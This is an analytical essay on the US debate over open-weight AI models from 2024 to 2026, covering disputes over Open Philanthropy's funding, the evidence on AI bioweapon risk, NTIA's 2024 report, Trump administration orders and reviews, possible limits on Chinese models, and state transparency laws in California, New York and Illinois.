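Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the most direct accusation. She told Politico that her superiors had repeatedly pressed staff to focus on global catastrophes to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant in 2016. Other researchers criticised the funding anonymously because they feared losing it. Their anonymity makes their claims hard to check, but their fear is some evidence of the funder's power.

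An employee of an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded described the opposite experience in 2023, writing that the funder had proposed only one project in a year and a half and that staff had chosen the rest. Both accounts could be accurate, since a funder that mostly hires people who already agree with it doesn't have to tell them what to think.

Muehlhauser defended Open Philanthropy in two exchanges with its critics after the 2024 election. He wrote that his team had looked for right-of-centre groups to fund for years and had found too few good ones, although millions of dollars were available. He also said that Open Philanthropy worked with people who were highly critical of it. A colleague later compiled examples of its staff and grantees criticising AI companies, to answer the suspicion that the funder protected those companies. The list included two journalists whom Open Philanthropy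 had never funded, and he corrected it.

One critic replied that what Open Philanthropy's staff wanted mattered less than what Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, would pay for, because Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for his own team, but conceded that Good Ventures did not think itself the right funder for some conservative advocacy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that the two organisations provide a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asks other donors to correct the organisations' blind spots. It also argues that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence, so a conservative group does better with recognisably conservative funders.

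Muehlhauser also wrote that he had thought since 2010, years before Anthropic existed, that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone would die or lose most of their power. This suggests that his grants followed his beliefs, and that a critic who wants to show distortion should look at which beliefs got funding. The Center is an even weaker example of a donor steering an advocate. Green-Lowe complained that he never found out what his would-be funders wanted, which would be strange if one of them had ordered the bill.

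Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic has become a larger issue as the company's value has grown. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated it at $500 million in November 2025 and reported that the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that the shares indirectly paid for METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models, and so compromised its safety reviews. His post drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it and said the stake might by then be worth more than $7 billion.

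Moskovitz answered that his foundation held all the shares and that he gained nothing personally. That rules out personal profit as a motive but doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, because a foundation that owns part of Anthropic has more to give away when Anthropic does well. METR refuses money from AI laboratories, though they let it use their models for free. Bass's claim isn't relevant to the 2024 proposals, since neither group behind them is known to have received any of this money.

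Several of the other attacks in 2026 were openly partisan. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* was about criminal-justice grants, unrelated to AI, that Open Philanthropy stopped making in 2021. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, argued that effective altruists had engineered the summer's calls to slow AI down. Most of its evidence is old jobs, shared donors and forum accounts. These show that the people knew one another, which nobody had denied, but they are much weaker evidence that the people planned the campaign together.

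The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* was equally partisan but made a better point about disclosure. It reported that two people who worked at the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First, a self-described movement of everyday people, and that the group's website did not mention them. The article also called the group a censorship vehicle, but based this mainly on the view that any talk of AI "safety" is a disguise for censorship.

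The same caution applies to industry. Obernolte talked with IBM before he publicly expressed doubts about licensing, but he may have found IBM's arguments better, or he may have disliked licensing from the start.

### Was the argument about biological weapons sound?

Knowing who funded a claim gives readers a reason to check it. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) checked one of the main arguments against open models. 1a3orn started with a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper that warned against publishing the weights of highly capable models, and followed each of its citations about biological weapons to the source.

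1a3orn applied two tests to the evidence against open models. It should show that a model gives people information they couldn't easily get elsewhere, which is the same as the marginal-risk test. It should also show that lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the main obstacle is growing the pathogen or obtaining the DNA, a well-informed chatbot helps very little.

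According to 1a3orn, none of the citations passed. Some were about other matters, and others were statements by AI companies. In one of these, Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models and concluded that the models might speed up an attacker, but it withheld the data. The rest depended on a single experiment with no control group, so nobody knew how participants would have done with a search engine alone. Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the papers that 1a3orn thought bad, and the post accused it of paying for research that would reach the same result whatever the facts were.

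The criticism of the evidence held up well. A researcher who worked on a later paper from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, agreed that without a comparison to web searches, the evidence did not show that current open models greatly increased the risk, but still thought future models would. The policy paper had a footnote denying any claim that existing models were already too dangerous, and 1a3orn admitted having paid too little attention to the distinction between existing and future models.

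The accusation about the funder held up less well. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access to it would do little good. Another reader noted that it had funded the Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher who had worked there argued, in a paper 1a3orn relied on, that the work of developing a biological weapon is a far bigger obstacle than the basic knowledge of how to make one. 1a3orn had found no discussion of the paper on forums for people worried about AI risk, so the bias may have come less from what the funder paid for than from what advocates chose to read and cite.

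RAND then published the kind of test 1a3orn wanted. In January 2024, after receiving $15 million from Open Philanthropy the previous year, it reported that teams planning a biological attack showed no statistically significant improvement when they used a language model rather than the internet alone. If Open Philanthropy could dictate RAND's results, it would not have wanted this one published two months before Gladstone's plan.

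The evidence has since moved towards the advocates. Coefficient Giving cites OpenAI's decision to place GPT-5 in its own "High" risk category for biological and chemical misuse. It also cites a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters, who expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists at certain laboratory problems. Models began to do so within months. Coefficient Giving was seeking donors when it wrote this, but it produced neither the rating nor the forecast.

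Even strong evidence of danger would not settle which models a law should cover. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that most of the specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological material are already open-source and have no guardrails. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to put their questions to an AI agent that runs such tools for them. A closed model could refuse to run them, but a law covering only the weights of the largest language models would leave the tools free to download.

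## Did the backlash change federal policy?

The federal government has not banned the publication of open weights or required a permit for it, and since 2025 it has officially encouraged developers to publish them. Critics of the 2024 proposals got most of what they wanted, but the backlash against Gladstone's plan and the Center's bill probably changed little, because neither came close to becoming policy. Critics more clearly changed federal decisions in 2026, when investors and chief executives resisted other plans.

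### The 2024 consultation

Federal officials were studying open weights before either group published its proposal. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and report back to him. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, asked for comments in February 2024 and accepted them until 27 March, shortly after Gladstone released its plan. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events, according to its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

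Mozilla and CDT were among those who argued against broad restrictions. The total of 332 comments doesn't show which side had more support, since a student's comment and a coalition's each count as one.

NTIA published its answer on 30 July 2024. It considered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed a serious security risk or could easily be modified to pose one. Its examples of such risks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control, much the same dangers that Gladstone had described. NTIA weighed restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. O'Brien (2024), *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source'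 AI*, covered the decision for the Associated Press under a headline that ended "for now at least".

For each risk, NTIA wanted officials to choose early signs of danger, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses. It also wanted them to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If open models took nine months to catch up and an agency needed a year to write a rule, the rule would arrive three months late. NTIA accepted that officials may never be able to remove an ability completely once an open model has it. It therefore recommended auditing the strongest closed models to learn what people would soon be able to download.

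Many of the critics' arguments reappear in NTIA's *Recommendations*. NTIA wrote that prohibiting releases immediately would stop researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they needed. It thought restrictions would heavily burden open developers and should require significant evidence of risk. Like CDT, it wanted a constitutional analysis before any restriction. Like Greg Allen, it thought much would depend on other countries adopting similar rules. It also suggested that controls on physical materials might sometimes work better than controls on models, as Howard had argued about DNA-printing machines. It warned that a fixed size threshold goes out of date, citing a Llama 3 model that beat a Llama 2 model almost nine times its size on several tests.

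But NTIA also kept the advocates' remedies available as possible future measures, including licensing before release, a complete ban on distributing a model, and a rule allowing the public to use a model only on the developer's servers. It thought the government could also require platforms such as Hugging Face to keep restricted weights off their sites. More immediately, it recommended criteria for deciding which models should undergo testing before anyone published their weights. An advocate of licensing could reasonably have concluded that NTIA had postponed restrictions rather than rejected them.

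NTIA only partly answered Edouard Harris's point that release is irreversible. It conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. Watching closed models would help if open models stayed well behind them. But NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and the Biden administration had less than six months left to build that capacity.

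The commenters probably influenced the result, since NTIA wrote that it based its findings "in large part" on their feedback and on its other meetings with outsiders. It also called its approach consistent with longstanding American policy favouring wide access to digital technology, so it might have reached a similar conclusion with less prompting. Either way, the critics were arguing about open weights in general, in a process that Biden had started months before Gladstone and the Center published anything.

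### From Biden's report to Trump's plan

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the only binding federal rule on model weights from this period. The AI diffusion rule required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted models whose weights were public. In May, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

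President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which had a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The section gave reasons that developers and investors had given before. Start-ups could build on open models without depending on the supplier of a closed model, businesses and governments could use them without sending sensitive data to another company, and academics needed access to weights for rigorous experiments.

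The White House left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", but asked agencies to create a supportive environment for developers who chose to do so. It also wanted start-ups and academics to have easier access to computing power, and it asked NTIA, which had studied possible restrictions in 2024, to help small businesses adopt open models.

The Action Plan went further than NTIA had in 2024. NTIA mainly asked whether open models added enough danger to justify limits, while the White House treated them as an asset in competition with other countries. The White House wanted leading open models to reflect American values because they might become global standards. This position was closer to Andreessen Horowitz's argument than to the one developers had made in 2023.

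### The voluntary review of 2026

The administration became interested in oversight again after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in software. White House staff spent months negotiating an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, David Sacks persuaded him to scrap it in a last-minute call, surprising Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Trump said publicly that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell 2026) reports that other technology leaders had also called him.

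Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order set no compute threshold, and the tests did not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which had worried Gladstone most alongside cyberattacks.

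Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". That list covers nearly everything for which the Center's bill would have required a permit, apart from hardware. However, the clause only limits how officials can interpret that section. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or agencies from using other powers, such as the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic that same month.

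On 4 August officials told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies how the review would work. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that it would cover only the most powerful closed models, "at least for now". Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending it to open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* described the exemption as a setback for Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a "regulatory regime" would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

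The government kept the framework itself secret, which drew criticism from Neil Chilson, who had fiercely attacked the Center's bill in 2024. He accepted that there might be grounds for classifying the tests but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. As of 13 October, the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered.

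Critics of licensing had expected it to suppress open models and protect closed laboratories. But in 2026 closed laboratories were submitting models to officials, while developers of open weights could publish without taking part. The exemption makes some sense on NTIA's reasoning, since tests on closed models give warning of what open ones may do later. But the warning is short if open models trail the best closed ones by only months, as experts told CNN. The exemption also drops NTIA's recommendation to test some models before anyone releases their weights, when a government can still prevent the release.

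### The threatened limits on Chinese models

The administration came closest to restricting open weights in July 2026. On 20 July Axios reported that officials were considering steps to block Americans from some of China's most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* relays Axios's account of earlier attempts. In 2025 the Commerce Department had discussed putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would probably have made American companies get a licence to use their technology. The department had also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Another idea was an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures.

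Officials dropped the earlier plans because some thought too much regulation would slow American innovation. Several of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, while officials concerned with national security had gained influence. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 then gave supporters of restrictions a new reason to act.

The White House official's claim that reports of a ban were "baseless speculation" is hard to reconcile with later reporting unless the official meant only a blanket ban. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, says the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on national-security grounds. *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, another Decoder article based on the Times, reports that Wiles, Bessent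 and Lutnick spent weeks debating stronger intervention. Five current and former officials and industry figures said the options had included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explained that the administration publicly kept its complaint about distillation separate from its view of open weights. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of theft, and Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms stole technology by distilling American models on an industrial scale. Officials could therefore punish a Chinese developer without claiming that publishing weights was dangerous, though the penalties could still have deprived American companies of the developer's models.

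The resistance that followed included the start-ups' letter of 22 July and a letter from Nvidia and its allies two days later. The Times reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta also made their case in private calls and messages because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to protect their own position. Sacks, by then outside the White House but still close to Trump, wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop," as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. After this outcry, the administration shelved the restrictions for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive.

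### What was in force by late November 2026

By November, officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November in The Straits Times, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

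The government adopted one restriction aimed at Chinese AI that month, but it applied to hardware. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reported new rules against the remote use of advanced American chips. Chinese companies had been able to train models this way in data centres outside China.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Effect on open weights |
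|---|---|---|
| Executive order on frontier models | In force since June | Creates no compulsory permit |
| Framework for the voluntary review | Presented to companies in August, text unpublished in mid-October | Open models exempt, though officials have considered including them |
| Limits on China's remote use of American chips | Adopted in November | None on publication, but makes training harder for Chinese developers |
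| Sanctions or blacklisting over distillation | Threatened in July, not imposed | Could cut Americans off from some Chinese models |
| Public disclosure of Chinese AI use | Under discussion | Would discourage companies from using Chinese models |
| Bar on Chinese open models in federal agencies and among contractors | Requested by two House chairs | Would end use by a large group of customers |

The administration's official position still favoured open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that on 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for them. Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* reports that five days earlier Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed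 any form of strict AI regulation.

The support consisted largely of statements and exemptions. Reuters reported only "a few steps" to help American open-weight developers, and the two House chairs were still asking for more computing power for those developers. The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security included crypto but not open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

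### How much did the critics cause?

Congress would almost certainly have passed neither Gladstone's plan nor the Center's bill, even if every developer and investor had ignored them. The best evidence on Gladstone's plan is Greg Allen's judgment, because he gave it when the plan came out, before its critics had time to influence policy. He thought Washington was very unlikely to adopt the training cap, though he was less definite about a ban on publishing weights. The Center's bill had no sponsor.

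The wider resistance, which began in 2023, may have made licensing less attractive before the two groups wrote anything. Congressman Obernolte's rejection of licensing is one sign of this, but it is weak evidence about the White House, the Commerce Department and Congress, which had different reasons for their actions.

The change of administration explains much of the shift in tone after 2024. Trump disliked the Biden administration's overall approach to AI, and he would probably have cancelled its executive order even if nobody had proposed licensing open weights. Policy on weights changed less than it appears, because the Biden administration had already declined to restrict them. The new administration abandoned the preparation for possible later restrictions.

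The election was not entirely separate from the backlash, though. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz publicly backed Trump in July 2024, and AI regulation was among their complaints about the Democrats. Krishnan had been a partner at their firm before he joined the White House, and Sacks was also a venture investor. Once such people held office, the critics no longer had to persuade the government from outside. This doesn't show that Gladstone's plan or the Center's bill put them in office, and the investors had many other reasons to support Trump, including his position on cryptocurrency.

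Competition with China gave the White House its main reason to promote American open models in 2025, and a reason to consider blocking Chinese ones a year later. It also weakened the case for restricting American releases, because the strongest open models were by then foreign. Diplomacy may also have helped delay action in 2026, since industry officials expected no tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, whatever Silicon Valley wanted. The security case against Kimi K3 was also weaker than the model's reputation suggested. In late July the American and British government testing institutes found its hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models.

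The evidence that lobbying changed federal decisions is much stronger for 2026 than for 2024. Reporters linked the cancelled signing in May to a call from Sacks, and the retreat in July to pressure from particular companies. They also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had spoken to Trump about a later plan for an industry-funded AI regulator and stalled it. These accounts rely mostly on unnamed officials, some of whom had lost the argument and may have exaggerated their opponents' influence. But the accounts agree with one another, and the order that Trump signed in June was narrower than the one he had cancelled.

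The successful lobbyists were investors and heads of large companies with direct access to the president, while the volunteer developers who had complained about Gladstone were much less visible. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, and the board announced his return on 23 November. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had intervened in the board's decision, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator worried that political trouble for Huang and Nvidia could lead to a crackdown on open weights.

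## Did the backlash turn advocates from bans to transparency rules?

Opponents of licensing did better in the states than in Washington, because the governors of California and New York insisted on weaker bills before signing. The resulting transparency laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but developers do not need approval to release a model. By August 2026 three states had enacted laws built around such plans, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. No state had banned the publication of weights or required a permit for it.

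The advocates' demands changed less than the laws did. The Center for AI Policy kept a permit requirement in its second bill, Gladstone continued to ask for licences, and several other groups now demand more than they did in 2024.

### The Center's second bill

On 29 April 2025, the Center replaced its 2024 bill with the Responsible AI Act, another model bill that Congress could adopt in whole or in part.

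| | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers of models from 10^24 FLOP upwards | Developers of the largest general-purpose systems, but nobody who spends less than $1 billion on training |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who judges safety | Officials, with help from private evaluators | Private auditors, whose work a new federal office checks |
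| Lawsuits by victims | Strict liability for harm | Open to groups with at least $1 billion in damage |
| AI chips | Tracking of "high-performance" hardware | Reports from wholesalers that sell 100 or more specialised chips in a quarter |
| Emergency powers | Up to a general moratorium | Kept, with compensation for innocent parties |
| Open models | Officials must weigh risks and benefits "fairly" | No provision in the Center's summaries |

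The new bill still required government approval. A developer would have hired independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. The federal office would have reviewed the audit and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing a permit, as the Center for AI Policy explained when it released the text.

For open-source developers, the $1 billion exemption mattered most because hardly any of them spent that much in 2025. Meta was the most likely exception, depending on whether the bill counted the cost of one model or the company's whole training budget. An open model from a developer above the threshold would have had much the same trouble as the imaginary Heron had under the 2024 criteria. An auditor would have had to conclude that its safeguards wouldn't last after release, but might still have passed it if the question was whether the model could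 cause a catastrophe at all. The lawsuit rule also became easier on developers, since a company whose published model helped someone do $10 million of damage would no longer have faced a private suit under the bill.

Green-Lowe explained the redraft in his 2025 appeal for money, writing that he wanted a "more Republican-friendly" scheme with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. Democrats held the White House and the Senate when the Center wrote its first bill, but Republicans held both, and the House, by the time it wrote its second. His explanation is the most direct statement of motive from either group, and it suggests the election prompted the change. He didn't mention open-source developers or Chilson.

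Friendly critics may have had some influence too. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had criticised the 2024 bill's lowest threshold, liability rules and definition of tracked hardware, and the 2025 bill improved on all three. The changes match his criticisms at least as well as they match Chilson's, which were mostly about permits and emergency powers, though this doesn't show that the Center was responding to him.

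Green-Lowe also described what he had learned from 406 meetings with congressional offices. When the Center's staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When they proposed mandatory audits, they were invited back to meet more senior people. Green-Lowe's view of the danger had not changed, and he thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce one. He changed his request because he saw nothing the Center could do to bring a moratorium about.

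Those meetings suggest one way the backlash could have mattered without persuading anybody. Staffers often asked what other groups thought of the Center's policy, because their bosses prefer bills that have a chance of passing. An office that knew Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would fight a licensing bill had a reason to avoid it, whatever it thought of their arguments. The Center employed an organiser to build relations with other interests, including the open-source movement. Green-Lowe said these conversations improved its policies, but he gave no example involving open models.

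The Center also began asking for smaller measures. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) asked Congress to legally protect employees who report dangers, to help AI companies with cybersecurity and require them to report breaches, and to make developers of the most powerful models write safety plans and share them with the government. The safety-plan rule is close to a transparency requirement, except that the public would not necessarily see the plans. By March the Center's main request was compulsory outside audits, which the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) presented as a national-security measure.

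The Center for AI Policy offered these as alternatives for offices that found the full bill too much. It admitted that the bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress in 2025, but called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival. The group had added transparency to its list of proposals and still included permits.

### What Gladstone asked for later

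Gladstone's June 2024 guide for Congress recommended a tiered licensing system for model developers, hardware suppliers and data-centre companies, and a liability regime covering accidents as well as deliberate misuse. It sounds milder than Gladstone's plan because it also asked for open hearings on licensing and liability. Its central principle was that developers should show "with high confidence" that a model will be safe and secure before they start developing it, which was stricter than anything in SB 1047. Only three months earlier, Edouard Harris had said that nobody knew how to measure the danger of an altered open model. An agency that took the principle literally could have approved very few models.

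The announcement of the guide doesn't mention open weights, but that is weak evidence of a retreat, because Gladstone's February summary also left out the idea of outlawing their publication. Gladstone doesn't appear to have withdrawn the idea since. In April 2025 the brothers published a study of how the United States could protect a national superintelligence project from Chinese spying and sabotage. It was mainly about theft and security rather than open release.

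In the June announcement, Edouard Harris described moving in the opposite direction, towards regulation. He said he and his brother had been sceptical about regulating the leading laboratories until people who worked there told them how poor safety and security were.

### California's first bill

SB 1047 was neither a ban nor a licensing law, though its opponents often treated it as one. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, a month before Gladstone's plan came out. It required developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train to write a safety plan, publish a redacted version, follow it and report safety incidents. They could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a weapon that killed large numbers of people. According to the California Legislature's digest, an outside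 auditor would check compliance every year, and the attorney general could demand the auditor's full report.

The rule on unreasonable risk was the one that worried open-source developers, because it also applied to altered versions of a model. A company would have had to consider how other people might modify its weights.

Wiener amended the bill to meet some of their objections. He limited the shutdown requirement to copies of a model that the developer still controlled. He also shifted responsibility for a fine-tuned model to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it. But removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the alteration the bill's critics feared most. In August he dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, and he replaced a duty to give "reasonable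 assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

Opposition to the bill was broad. The newsletter From the New World, whose author wrote against the bill in Reason, lists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the senior researchers who opposed it, and Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna among the California Democrats in Congress who did. Green-Lowe, on the other side of the debate, also thought pressure from the state's congressional delegation had swayed the governor.

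Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He made no argument about open weights. Taken at face value, his objections supported a law that covered more models.

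### How California got SB 53

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still singled out the largest models by the computing power used to train them, so his stated objection to SB 1047 explains little of the difference between the two bills. They differ far more in the duties they place on developers. SB 53 has no prohibition on unreasonably risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no yearly audit.

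Much of the work in between fell to a group of experts whom Newsom had asked to advise him, led by Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions in June, emphasising transparency, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe, and Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 white paper on licensing that had provoked Howard's essay. So the bill's critics had a large part, though not the only one, in shaping what came next.

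SB 53 began as a much smaller bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblowers, which Bennett (2025) described in *Analysis of SB 53*, prepared for a committee hearing that July. The state Senate had already passed that version by 37 votes to 0. Wiener then added the transparency duties, drawing on the working group's report, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that senators agreed on them.

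The final law requires developers of frontier models to publish detailed safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report safety concerns, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. Fines reach $1 million per violation, according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025). That is a small sum for the companies involved, and the law relies more on publicity than on punishment. If a company publishes a plan and ignores it, journalists, investors and prosecutors can point to the specific commitments it broke.

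The law accommodates open release in two ways. Its security provision concerns *unreleased* weights, so a company does not have to secure weights it has already released. Its definition of catastrophic risk also contains a marginal-risk test. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example one in which a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. But it excludes information that anyone could already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

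That exception adopts the argument developers made in 2024, but it doesn't let the baseline rise with each model release. Under SB 53, a developer can defend a model's advice on making a toxin by pointing to textbooks and search results, but not by showing that an earlier open model gave the same advice.

### New York's bill and the AI Alliance

Despite the California veto, New York's legislature passed a bill less than nine months later with the kind of rule that had made SB 1047 so contentious. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed on 12 June 2025, prohibited deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

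The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI, wrote to legislative leaders that the bill would effectively block frontier open-source releases in New York. It argued that an open developer can't foresee or prevent every misuse, so a vague standard of "unreasonable risk" would make the developer responsible for what strangers did with its model. It called it infeasible to report unauthorised access to released weights within 72 hours, as the bill would require. It also thought the rules on distillation would discourage developers from building small models from large ones, and that New Yorkers would be left with a few proprietary systems.

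The Alliance was right that the standard was vague, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised against publishing a model with worrying test results. But "effectively blocking" overstates the Act's effect on a model that tests well. The Act's standard was based on how much risk a release created, whereas most of the criteria in the Center's 2024 bill were based on how much control the developer kept.

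The reporting complaint is weaker. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the 72 hours began only when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to believe that one had occurred, which falls short of a duty to watch every copy. The Alliance also told readers that the Act would bind anyone who spent more than $5 million on computing for a frontier or distilled model. But the text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also had a $100 million test, so a start-up that had spent $6 million distilling one model would have been exempt.

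Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, as DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reports. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version entirely and replaces it with one whose operative section is headed "transparency requirements". The new version drops the prohibition on risky releases, which was the main basis for the Alliance's warning.

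| | Could it forbid a release? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, for unreasonable risk | 72 hours | A share of the model's computing cost |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Yes, for unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
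| RAISE as amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois followed with SB 315. Like the California and New York laws, it concerns safety frameworks, in which a developer writes down how it will find and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI grouped the three together in its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation as sharing common requirements. Khan, who analysed the blueprint, described them as recent and pending laws, and by August ARI counted three enacted statutes.

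### Who forced the change?

The 2024 presidential election can explain the Center's redraft, but it poorly explains the changes in California and New York. Both governors were Democrats, and Newsom rejected one California bill and signed the other. The governors' veto power drove the changes in those states. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and he presented his new text as carrying out recommendations that Newsom had asked for. In New York, the sponsors got the stronger bill through both houses and lost the prohibition only when the bill reached the governor.

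The backlash mattered in California and New York to the extent that it influenced the governors. The case that it did is fairly good in California, where researchers, investors and members of Congress all lobbied against SB 1047 and one of the bill's opponents then helped lead the working group. In New York the Alliance was one of many opponents, and it's unclear from the outcome whose pressure counted. Developers' complaints about Gladstone and the Center had almost nothing to do with either outcome, because state legislators were arguing about their own bills.

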